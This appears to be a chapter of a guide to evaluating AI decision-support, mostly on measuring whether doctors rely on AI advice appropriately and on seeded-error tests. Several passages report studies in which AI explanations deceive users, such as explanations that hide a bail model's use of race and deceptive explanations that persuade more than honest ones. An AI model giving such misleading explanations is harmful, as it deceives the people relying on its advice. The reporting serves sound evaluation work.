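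The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes that manipulation is harmful in itself. She argues that it usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that much of it, in courtship for example, is benign or even valuable. Many philosophers hold that manipulation is usually wrong but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. A friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner may be justified, although another way of helping her would have been better. In the clinic, designers nearly always have an alternative to manipulation, because they can show the doctor the balanced list.

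*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a further reason for caution that doesn't depend on the value of autonomy. Manipulation replaces the choice of the person directly affected with that of an outsider, who is likely to lack important information. Here the patient is the person most directly affected, but the doctor can ask him questions that the system cannot. She may learn, for example, that another hospital scanned the leg that morning. A message designed to stop her thinking also stops her from using that kind of information.

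The defence is also weak because designers write the message before anyone knows which recommendations will be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors who see the balanced list follow 80% of correct scan recommendations and 30% of mistaken ones, while doctors who see the false deadline follow 95% of both. Which message leads to better decisions would then depend heavily on the system's accuracy.

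| Out of 100 scan recommendations | Correct decisions with balanced list | Correct decisions with false deadline | Needless scans with balanced list | Needless scans with false deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 are right | 79 | 86 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 60 are right | 76 | 59 | 12 | 38 |

When the system is right 90% of the time, the deadline produces more correct decisions than the balanced list, so the company's defence has some merit. But automatically scanning all these patients would produce 90 correct decisions, four more than the deadline, so the defence supports automation better than it supports pressuring doctors. When the system's accuracy is below about 81%, the balanced list produces more correct decisions because doctors can still reject bad advice.

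### When the explanation itself misleads

An explanation written in good faith may mislead a doctor as badly as one written to deceive. This can happen when the reasons on the screen are not the ones that produced the recommendation. Many explanation tools build a simple description of a complicated model and check how often the two give the same answer. A close match does not guarantee that the description includes the factors the model uses. For example, a model might deny bail to everyone of one race, in a city where 96% of that group and 4% of everyone else live in the northern districts. The explanation "the model denies bail to people from the northern districts" would match 96% of its decisions without mentioning race.

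Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, tested whether such explanations could mislead people who know the subject. They built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, which their participants considered unacceptable. They then generated explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but used related factors in place of race and gender. Domain experts who saw these explanations were much more willing to trust the model than those whose explanations revealed its use of race and gender. The model was the same, so the difference in trust came from the explanations. However, the study measured trust in the model as a whole, and an expert who says she trusts a model may still question its advice on a particular defendant.

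The doctor examining the swollen calf could have the same problem. The system may have recommended a scan because patients from that clinic usually get one, while the screen cites the swelling and the flight. The swelling and the flight are still good medical reasons for a scan, and she can weigh them as she would a colleague's argument. But she can't use them to predict when the system is likely to fail. If she believes it responds to swelling, she will trust it with a patient from another clinic, where the pattern it relies on may not hold.

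Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. Danry and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems...*, ran an online experiment with 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations. Participants judged whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI system that classified each headline as true or false. Some systems gave only the classification, and others added an honest or deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong classification alone did.

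Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect participants from the deceptive explanations, and neither did trusting AI less. Participants did find explanations less credible when the stated reason, even if true, would not support the conclusion. A doctor who can follow an argument about blood clots may therefore notice when its logic fails, but she is less likely to notice a problem if the argument is valid and rests on a false medical claim that she cannot check. The experiment used headlines, whereas a doctor in a clinic has a patient in front of her and more at stake. It also used explanations written to deceive. A mistaken system can produce an equally plausible defence of its mistake, and the doctor cannot tell from the text whether anyone meant to mislead her.

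Explanations may therefore make users more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, much as the false deadline does. This could partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people working with AI. Gains from accepting right advice may have cancelled out losses from accepting wrong advice, although the average would also stay the same if users ignored the explanations. To tell these possibilities apart, an evaluator has to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

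### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can assess a message without deciding which philosopher is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a suggestion by the philosopher Anne Barnhill that, in much applied work, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that made people complain and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. Searching for suspicious phrases is not enough, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. These questions cover the features that separate the five messages, and the ways an explanation can mislead:

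- Would the message still work if the user knew why it takes this form and who benefits when she agrees? The lawsuit warning would probably lose much of its force.
- Is every statement true, including any deadline, and did the designers select evidence for and against the advice by the same standard?
- Does the message make the user more afraid or more hurried than the designers think the case justifies?
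- Do different users see different messages about the same case? If so, the reviewer needs to know what data the system uses to choose between them, and should look at the versions that real users receive.
- How did the developers choose this version, and what did they reward the system for in training? A record that mentions only acceptance rates is a warning sign.
- How easily can the user say no, and does the message come back after she has done so?
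- Does the recommendation change when the reviewer alters the facts that the explanation cites? If it never does, the explanation probably doesn't describe how the system reached its advice. A single unchanged recommendation proves less, because the remaining facts may have been enough to support it.
- Does the message help users reject the advice when it is wrong?

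## Measuring whether users follow the advice when they should

To report results for right and wrong advice separately, an evaluator needs to know what the user thought before seeing the advice. The usual procedure comes from psychological research on advice between people. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), much of that research uses a "judge", who decides, and an "advisor", who recommends. When the user is the judge and a decision-support system is the advisor, the evaluator records what the user answers before and after seeing the advice, and compares both answers and the advice with the correct answer.

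Suppose a hospital tries this with the records of 200 past patients who had a swollen calf and whose later scans showed whether they had a clot. For each patient, a doctor answers "clot" or "no clot", sees the system's answer, and then keeps or changes her own.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that uses only the cases where either the user's first answer or the system's advice was right, but not both. The user can then keep her answer or switch, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows them with invented results for the 200 patients.

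| Doctor's first answer | System's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 (correct AI reliance: she switched) | 10 (incorrect self-reliance: she kept her answer) |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 (correct self-reliance: she kept her answer) | 12 (over-reliance: she switched) |

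The last two rows give two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of right switches divided by the number of cases where the user was wrong and the advice right. Here it is 30/40, or 0.75.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of right refusals divided by the number of cases where the user was right and the advice wrong. Here it is 8/20, or 0.40.

A doctor who always accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. One who accepted all advice would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who ignored the system would score the reverse.

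The advice raised the doctor's accuracy from 70% (140 of 200 cases) to 79% (158 of 200), which would look like a success if nothing else were reported. But the system alone was right in 80% of cases, and in 90% at least one of the two was right before the doctor made her final choice. The advice corrected 30 of her mistakes but led her into 12 new ones, more than half of the 20 cases in which she could have caught the system's error because her own first answer was right.

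Some researchers combine the two kinds of appropriate reliance into a single figure, which can hide a lack of progress on one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to a system's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

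### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Many studies use simpler measures. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for two of them:

- Agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all final answers
- Switch rate = answers changed to match the advice / cases where the first answer differed from the advice

In the example, the doctor's agreement rate is 182/200, or 91%. This overstates her reliance, because in 140 of those cases she had given the same answer before seeing the system's. Her switch rate leaves these cases out and is 42/60, or 70%, but it still counts switches to wrong answers the same as switches to right ones.

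A hypothetical colleague gives the same first answers as the doctor and also switches 42 times, but she switches in all 40 cases where the system corrects her and in only two where it misleads her. Her agreement rate is still 91% and her switch rate 70%, but her final accuracy is 89%, ten points higher than the doctor's.

For answers that are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

- Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

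Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a clot at 20%, the system estimates 60%, and she revises her estimate to 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the system's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. Logg, Minson and Moore used this measure in *Algorithm Appreciation*.

The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the user moved closer to the truth. Because the formula ignores direction, a doctor who reacted against the advice and lowered her estimate to 10% would also score 0.25. The weight is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice. An average can also mislead, because a group in which everyone moves halfway to the advice scores the same as one in which half the users adopt it and half ignore it. A higher weight isn't always better, because overlap reduces how much weight the user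 should give the advice.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an influence index, which measures how much closer the user's answers move to the system's after she sees the advice. The index is her agreement with the system after the advice minus her agreement before it, with both figures corrected for the agreement expected by chance. If "clot" and "no clot" are equally common among the answers in the example, chance would produce 50% agreement. The doctor's 70% agreement before the advice then becomes 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Her 91% afterwards becomes 0.82, so the index is 0.42.

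Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies, two of which had almost identical agreement rates but different influence indexes. In one, 12 radiologists judged 120 knee MRI scans with a simulated system that was right 80% of the time. In the other, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays with a real model that was right 78% of the time. The agreement rate was 0.71 for the MRI scans and 0.72 for the X-rays, but the influence index was about zero for the MRI scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. With advice, the odds of a right answer doubled in the X-ray study but rose by only 6% in the MRI study.

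Wrong advice rarely misled the radiologists, but they kept their own wrong answers far more often than they switched to right advice. A hospital that looked only at the 71% agreement rate might think the radiologists were using the system well. The X-ray figures are much less certain because they come from just 84 decisions. Like the switch rate, the influence index doesn't measure how well users distinguish right advice from wrong, so the doctor in the example and her more discerning colleague would both score 0.42.

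### Relying too much, or on the wrong recommendations

The doctor in the example fell short of the 90% accuracy she could have reached. She may have followed the system too often, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the user's first answer, the system's advice and the information about the case. Whenever the user's answer and the system's differ, the ideal decision-maker picks the one more likely to be right.

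The comparison uses four levels of accuracy, here with the figures from the example:

- The baseline is what the better of the two would achieve alone, which is the system's 80%.
- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve. It is 90% if the information about each patient always reveals which answer is right.
- The constrained benchmark is what she would achieve if she had to follow the advice exactly as often as the doctor did, in 42 of the 60 disagreements. She would choose the 40 cases where the system was right and two where it was wrong, and reach 89%.
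- The doctor's actual accuracy is 79%.

The gap between 90% and 89% is the reliance loss, which comes from following the advice too often or too rarely. The gap between 89% and 79% is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between the baseline and the benchmark, which is ten points here, so the losses become 0.1 and 1. Nearly all of the doctor's loss is discrimination loss, so she needs help recognising which recommendations are wrong. A general warning to trust the system less would address only the one-point reliance loss.

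These results depend on how much the doctor could have known. Suppose instead that nothing in the records distinguishes the 40 disagreements where the system was right from the 20 where she was. The ideal decision-maker would then follow the system in all 60, because it is right in two out of three, and her accuracy would be 80%. By that standard, a doctor who followed it in 42 relied on it too little. The two ratios don't reflect this, because they depend only on how each decision turned out. A doctor who follows advice that is 90% likely to be right may have made the best possible decision even if the advice proves wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore use "over-reliance" in an unusual sense, to mean following the advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

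The benchmark is also hard to estimate. If every patient's record is different, an analyst who knows the outcomes can always find some detail that seems to explain who was right, and will set the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues use that figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, work out the best choice for each group, and check the result on cases they had set aside.

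Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows why the separation matters. Participants answered questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve accuracy because they made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the system more often than they should have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to help people see when the system is likely to fail, instead of trying to adjust their overall trust.

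In another reanalysed experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Telling them the system's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, but a similar reliance loss. However, the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting complementarity.

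The framework assumes that the user ends up with either her own answer or the system's, so it doesn't yet cover estimates that fall in between. It also doesn't show why someone is bad at judging when to follow the advice. The doctor may misjudge when the system is reliable or when she is, and these problems need different remedies.

### What asking for a first answer changes

All of these measures except the agreement rate need the user's first answer, but asking for it may change how she behaves. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the system's prediction straight away, while others had to make their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. The reanalysis found that people who answered first followed the advice at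 a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. If a hospital tests a system by asking doctors for a first answer, then installs a version that shows the advice as soon as they open a record, it hasn't measured how doctors use the installed version.

First answers can also stop being independent as a test goes on. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in the UK to decide from lists of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two systems. The researchers had trained one system on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, which made it recommend dengue too often. As the trials with the dengue-heavy system went on, participants became more likely to choose dengue even before they saw its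 advice. An evaluator who treated these first answers as independent would record people as agreeing with the system on their own, when it had already changed how they judged the symptoms.

The same experiment shows that the two ratios also depend on the kind of mistakes a system makes. The researchers showed participants 30 right and 30 wrong recommendations from each system, so both appeared equally accurate. Average relative AI reliance was 0.55 with the balanced system and 0.12 with the other, while relative self-reliance was 0.58 and 0.75 respectively. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the repeated dengue diagnoses and stopped following the system's advice, even when it was right. A hospital would therefore need to measure its doctors' reliance again after an update that changed the system's typical mistakes, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

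An evaluator can keep advice from influencing users' first answers by having them judge every case alone before they see any advice, as Guo and colleagues do in a worked example. But users then see each case twice, and may do better the second time for that reason alone. To test whether asking for a first answer affects final accuracy, the evaluator can require one from a random half of the users, as Chang and colleagues did in ChatBench, and compare the two halves.

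### When the user and the system agree

In 140 of the 200 cases in the example, the doctor's first answer matched the advice. Nobody can tell from her answers whether the advice affected her in those cases, so the two ratios leave them out. But the advice may still have done harm in the 20 cases where both were wrong, because the doctor might have reconsidered if the system had not confirmed her mistake.

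Campagner and colleagues try to recover some of this information by asking users how confident they are before and after the advice. Their measure of appropriate reliance gives credit when the user and the system are both right and the user becomes more confident, or when both are wrong and she becomes less confident. But a doctor who is already certain can't become more confident, and one who knows that the system used the same evidence as she did has little reason to. This may be why users in the X-ray study scored below chance (−0.22) on a related measure of appropriate reliance, even though the advice had doubled their odds of being right. Confidence ratings are worth collecting, but it is safer to report them separately.

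### What studies report

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how researchers measure reliance. They selected 22 studies from 729 search results, leaving out those that looked only at measures such as accuracy, agreement or switching. The 22 studies therefore probably measure appropriate reliance better than average.

| Measure | Studies reporting it, out of 22 |
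|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy where the first answer differed from the advice | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Five of the studies reported over-reliance without under-reliance. On that measure alone, a design that made users reject all advice would look perfect.

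Researchers also calculate over-reliance in different ways. One common method counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, whatever the user's first answer was. The doctor in the example followed wrong advice in 32 of 40 cases, so her rate would be 80%. If the evaluator counts only the cases where she started with the right answer, her rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the same 12 cases by all 60 disagreements, which gives 20%. The published over-reliance rates of two products may therefore differ because the formulas differ, so a buyer comparing them should ask for the number of cases behind each rate.

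Twenty of the 22 studies also asked participants about their impressions, such as how much they trusted the system or how confident they felt. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Even if the correlation were perfect, a questionnaire would predict only how often people follow advice, not whether they follow the right advice.

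A hospital can't simply use figures from these studies either. Twenty of the studies used crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and almost half set tasks outside the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated system. Raees and Papangelis also note that most studies measure reliance in one-off sessions, so they provide little evidence of how it changes as users get to know a system.

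### How many cases a test needs

A hospital that runs its own test will need more cases than it might expect. The doctor's relative self-reliance of 0.40 comes from only 20 of her 200 cases. If those cases are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.61, so she might catch more than half of the system's errors or less than a quarter. The interval for her relative AI reliance is somewhat narrower, from 0.60 to 0.86.

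Relative self-reliance is harder to measure when the system is more accurate. If a system is right 95% of the time, a doctor is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor will be right and the system wrong in only 4.5% of cases. Collecting 100 such cases would take more than 2,200 patients, and even more if the doctor and the system tend to make the same mistakes. Some evaluators therefore deliberately make some of the advice wrong.

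## Testing users with advice that is deliberately wrong

In a seeded-error test, an evaluator plants mistakes in the advice and records how often users catch them. Skitka's flight simulation was an early example. An accurate system makes few real errors to test with, but a hospital using this method can still show each doctor ten wrong recommendations in an afternoon. However, the evaluator decides what the mistakes look like and how common they are, and both choices affect the result.

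### How to plant the errors

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its doctors would notice bad advice about swollen calves. It takes the records of past patients whose scans settled the diagnosis and replaces some of the system's correct recommendations with wrong ones. For a patient who had a clot, the wrong recommendation might be painkillers, with the stated reason that both calves measure the same, even though the record on the same screen shows that one is three centimetres thicker.

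A planted error should look like one the system could make. The system's own past mistakes are the best source, and wrong advice should match right advice in length, tone and layout. A competent user must also be able to catch the error from the evidence in front of her, or following the advice would not show automation bias. To check this, a few experienced doctors who are not taking part can try beforehand to find each error from the record alone. Some of the errors should be missing warnings, because users who catch wrong instructions may still overlook problems the system failed to flag.

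The evaluator shuffles the cases separately for each doctor, so nobody can spot a pattern and tiredness affects right and wrong advice equally. She should also give some doctors right advice on a case and others wrong advice on the same case, so that the difficulty of the case can't explain a difference in their answers.

A full test has three groups:

| Group | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No advice | How well users do alone |
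| Advice without errors | How much right advice adds |
| Advice with planted errors | How much users lose when some of it is wrong |

Skitka compared students who had a faulty aid with students who had none. Other tests compare faulty advice with error-free advice, without an unaided group. These tests can't measure the benefit of having an aid, though they make the harm from faulty advice easy to see.

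The people who mark the answers should not know which group each doctor was in. They may guess the group when an answer repeats a planted error, so the evaluator should finalize the marking scheme before anyone sees the answers.

Doctors who agree to take part need to know that the system can be wrong, but if the evaluator tells them how many errors she has planted, they will look for errors harder than they do at work. Afterwards she should ask which recommendations they doubted, since a doctor who noticed an error but followed the advice anyway needs different help from one who never noticed it. Then she should tell every participant what was wrong and why, or a doctor could treat patients based on a plausible falsehood about blood clots. The cases can later be used for training. *Do as AI say*, an earlier study of physicians, suggested showing new users a system's strengths and weaknesses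 with a library of selected test cases.

### A trial with 44 doctors

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a test of this kind in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For 22 doctors, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The other 22 received error-free recommendations. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted them, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

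The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Under its scoring scheme, a doctor earned 18 points for the most accurate main diagnosis or nine for a reasonable alternative, with fewer points for other plausible diagnoses, findings for and against them, and sensible next steps. "Accuracy" in this trial means the percentage of available points, so a doctor who got the main diagnosis wrong could still earn some. Three reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

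Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the main diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Twenty hours of training didn't fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. It may still have helped them, but the trial can't show this because all 44 had the training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, later tested a nudge meant to reduce the effect of wrong advice.

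### From half the advice to one case in twenty

A hospital is unlikely to buy a system that is wrong half the time, so the 11.6-point loss needs to be recalculated for a more realistic error rate. Suppose the errors lowered doctors' scores only on the three cases that contained them. Since these were half of the cases, the average loss on each was twice 11.6, or about 23 points. If a system gave wrong advice in 5% of cases, the average loss across all cases would be 5% of 23, or about 1.2 points. The same calculation with the adjusted difference gives a loss of 28 points per case with wrong advice and 1.4 points overall.

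| Share of advice that is wrong | Average loss if each error costs as much as in the trial | Average loss if each error costs the doctor her whole score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.6 points | 42.5 points |
| 20% | 4.6 points | 17.0 points |
| 5% | 1.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

The figures in the middle column could be too high or too low. A doctor who notices one error may start to doubt the correct recommendations too. Part of the 11.6-point drop would then come from doctors rejecting good advice, and each wrong recommendation would have lowered the score by less than 23 points. An evaluator can check this by reporting scores for right and wrong recommendations separately within the group that saw errors.

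The more worrying possibility is that doctors catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Earlier research on automation, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite in a study discussed below, found that people scrutinise an aid less as they come to trust it. Checking also finds errors less often. If a check takes five minutes, a doctor who checks everything will find an error about every ten minutes when half the advice is wrong, but about every 100 minutes when 5% is. With patients waiting, she may reasonably stop checking. Each remaining error would then do more damage than the trial suggests, although at a 5% error rate the average loss can't exceed the 4.2 points in the right-hand column.

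Testing doctors at a realistic error rate takes many more cases. At 5%, each doctor in the trial by Qazi and colleagues would have had to diagnose 60 cases instead of six to meet three errors. An approach that needs fewer cases is to place the same error near the start for some doctors and after a long run of correct advice for others. If the second group misses it more often, a test full of errors overestimates how many errors doctors will catch.

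### What the right advice was worth

The 23 points are the difference between doctors' scores with right advice and with wrong advice, so they combine how much right advice raises a doctor's unaided score with how much wrong advice lowers it. The size of each effect matters a great deal to a buyer, but nobody can work it out without an unaided group.

Suppose the doctors would have scored 75% without ChatGPT, a figure invented for illustration. Right advice then added about ten points and wrong advice took away about 13. A system that was wrong 5% of the time would give an average score of 83.7%, nearly nine points better than no system, and it would stay useful until about 43% of its advice was wrong. If the doctors would have scored 84% alone, however, a system with the same 5% error rate would make their average score slightly worse. The published scores are consistent with both assumptions.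 The calculation also gives equal weight to points gained and points lost, but a point lost by missing a clot may matter more than a point gained elsewhere.

Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, counted both the mistakes that AI advice corrected and those it caused. In the first, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers did not plant these errors, but they took the images from several sources, some of them unlike the system's training data.

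Rosbach and colleagues counted reversals by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched sides to agree with the system. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

The researchers report this as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 overturned correct judgements divided by all 560 aided estimates. It is easy to misread as the share of correct judgements that were overturned. The 560 include estimates where the system was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, and neither kind could produce an overturned correct judgement. If, say, the expert was right and the system wrong in 100 of the 560, the experts gave way in 38% of those cases. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% matches the 6% to 11%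 found in other medical fields, though those studies may have used different denominators.

On this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, yet it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results can be true because moving an estimate from 24% to 26% barely changes the average error but may put the estimate on the other side of the line. Estimates also shift by small amounts without advice. Nobody repeated the task unaided, so some of the 38 reversals, and some of the 29, may be ordinary inconsistency between estimates made two weeks apart.

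The second study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found a very different balance. Of 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI assistance, 477 (9.1%) changed from wrong to right and 32 (0.6%) became less accurate. Pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one in only 12 cases. Another 81 diagnoses matched a wrong answer from the system, but the same pathologist had already been wrong without assistance.

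A hospital choosing between the two systems would prefer the second. However, the 0.6% doesn't show that pathologists are good at catching the system's errors, because they have few errors to catch when the system is rarely wrong. A buyer needs both an ordinary trial like this one, which measures the overall benefit at the system's real error rate, and a seeded-error test, which measures what happens when the advice is wrong.

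### Whether users learn from outcomes

Wrong advice would do less lasting harm if users noticed from the outcomes of their cases that it was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether users do notice, in two experiments with 223 doctors. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease with a new drug. Labels, supposedly from an AI system, marked half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

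| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| True effectiveness (the difference) | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
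| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |

Doctors rated the drug about 20 points more effective in the group with the better label, and in the second experiment they thought a useless drug worked. By following the labels, they had shaped the evidence they saw. A typical doctor in that experiment treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and 11 "less sensitive" ones, of whom about eight recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but she saw twice as many successes in the first group. To discover that the drug did nothing, she needed to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but she had left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Doctors who gave more doses also tended to rate the drug higher, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

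Some doctors may also have given high ratings because they reported the percentage of patients who recovered with the drug instead of the difference the drug made. That percentage was 70, close to the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. This would not explain why the two labels produced different ratings. The labels may have had the same effect regardless of who doctors thought had written them, since the researchers had earlier found a similar pattern among internet users without attributing the labels to an AI.

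Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the labels could have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and were trained by their profession to follow established classifications. This is a good defence of their first few decisions but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. A hospital should therefore not count on its doctors to notice a faulty system from their patients' results.

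Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Some participants also received immediate feedback.

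Shaw and Nave found that people did much better with an accurate assistant than with a faulty one. The difference was 0.81 on Cohen's h, a standard scale for comparing percentages, or about the gap between getting 30% and 70% of answers right. Using the assistant also raised people's confidence, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both their intuition and their own reasoning.

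In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The bonus and feedback changed how well people did overall, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate. Because the same people received both, the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

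"Surrender" describes a state of mind, and the main evidence for it is people's answers. Someone who can't solve a puzzle may reasonably accept the assistant's answer, but these participants had everything they needed to check it. For example, if the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. In that respect, the puzzles are a fairer test of over-reliance than questions whose answers users can't check.

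### When users may say "I don't know"

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can ask a colleague or order another test, and a seeded-error test should give her the same options. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined whether advice makes people less likely to say they don't know instead of guessing.

In five experiments with 3,132 participants, researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could decline to answer, and some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be explained as sensible use of a reliable tool. In three of the experiments, half of the participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost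 ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by saying they didn't know.

| Experiment | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2, advice on request, no payment | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with payment | 21% | 2% |
| 3, advice on request, no payment | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with payment and reminders | 41% | 8% |
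| 4, advice shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% |
| 4, with payment and reminders | 39% | 7% |

Participants with AI also gave fewer right answers. When no money was at stake, they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for participants without it. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the second experiment, average confidence when no money was at stake rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

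Financial incentives helped a little. Participants asked for advice less often, and in the second experiment the share of right answers among those with AI rose from 10% to 17%. But the payment rule made answering worthwhile only if a person was more likely to be right than wrong. These participants got 17% of answers right, withheld 2% and got the rest wrong, so they lost an average of more than six cents a question. They would have lost nothing by admitting ignorance every time.

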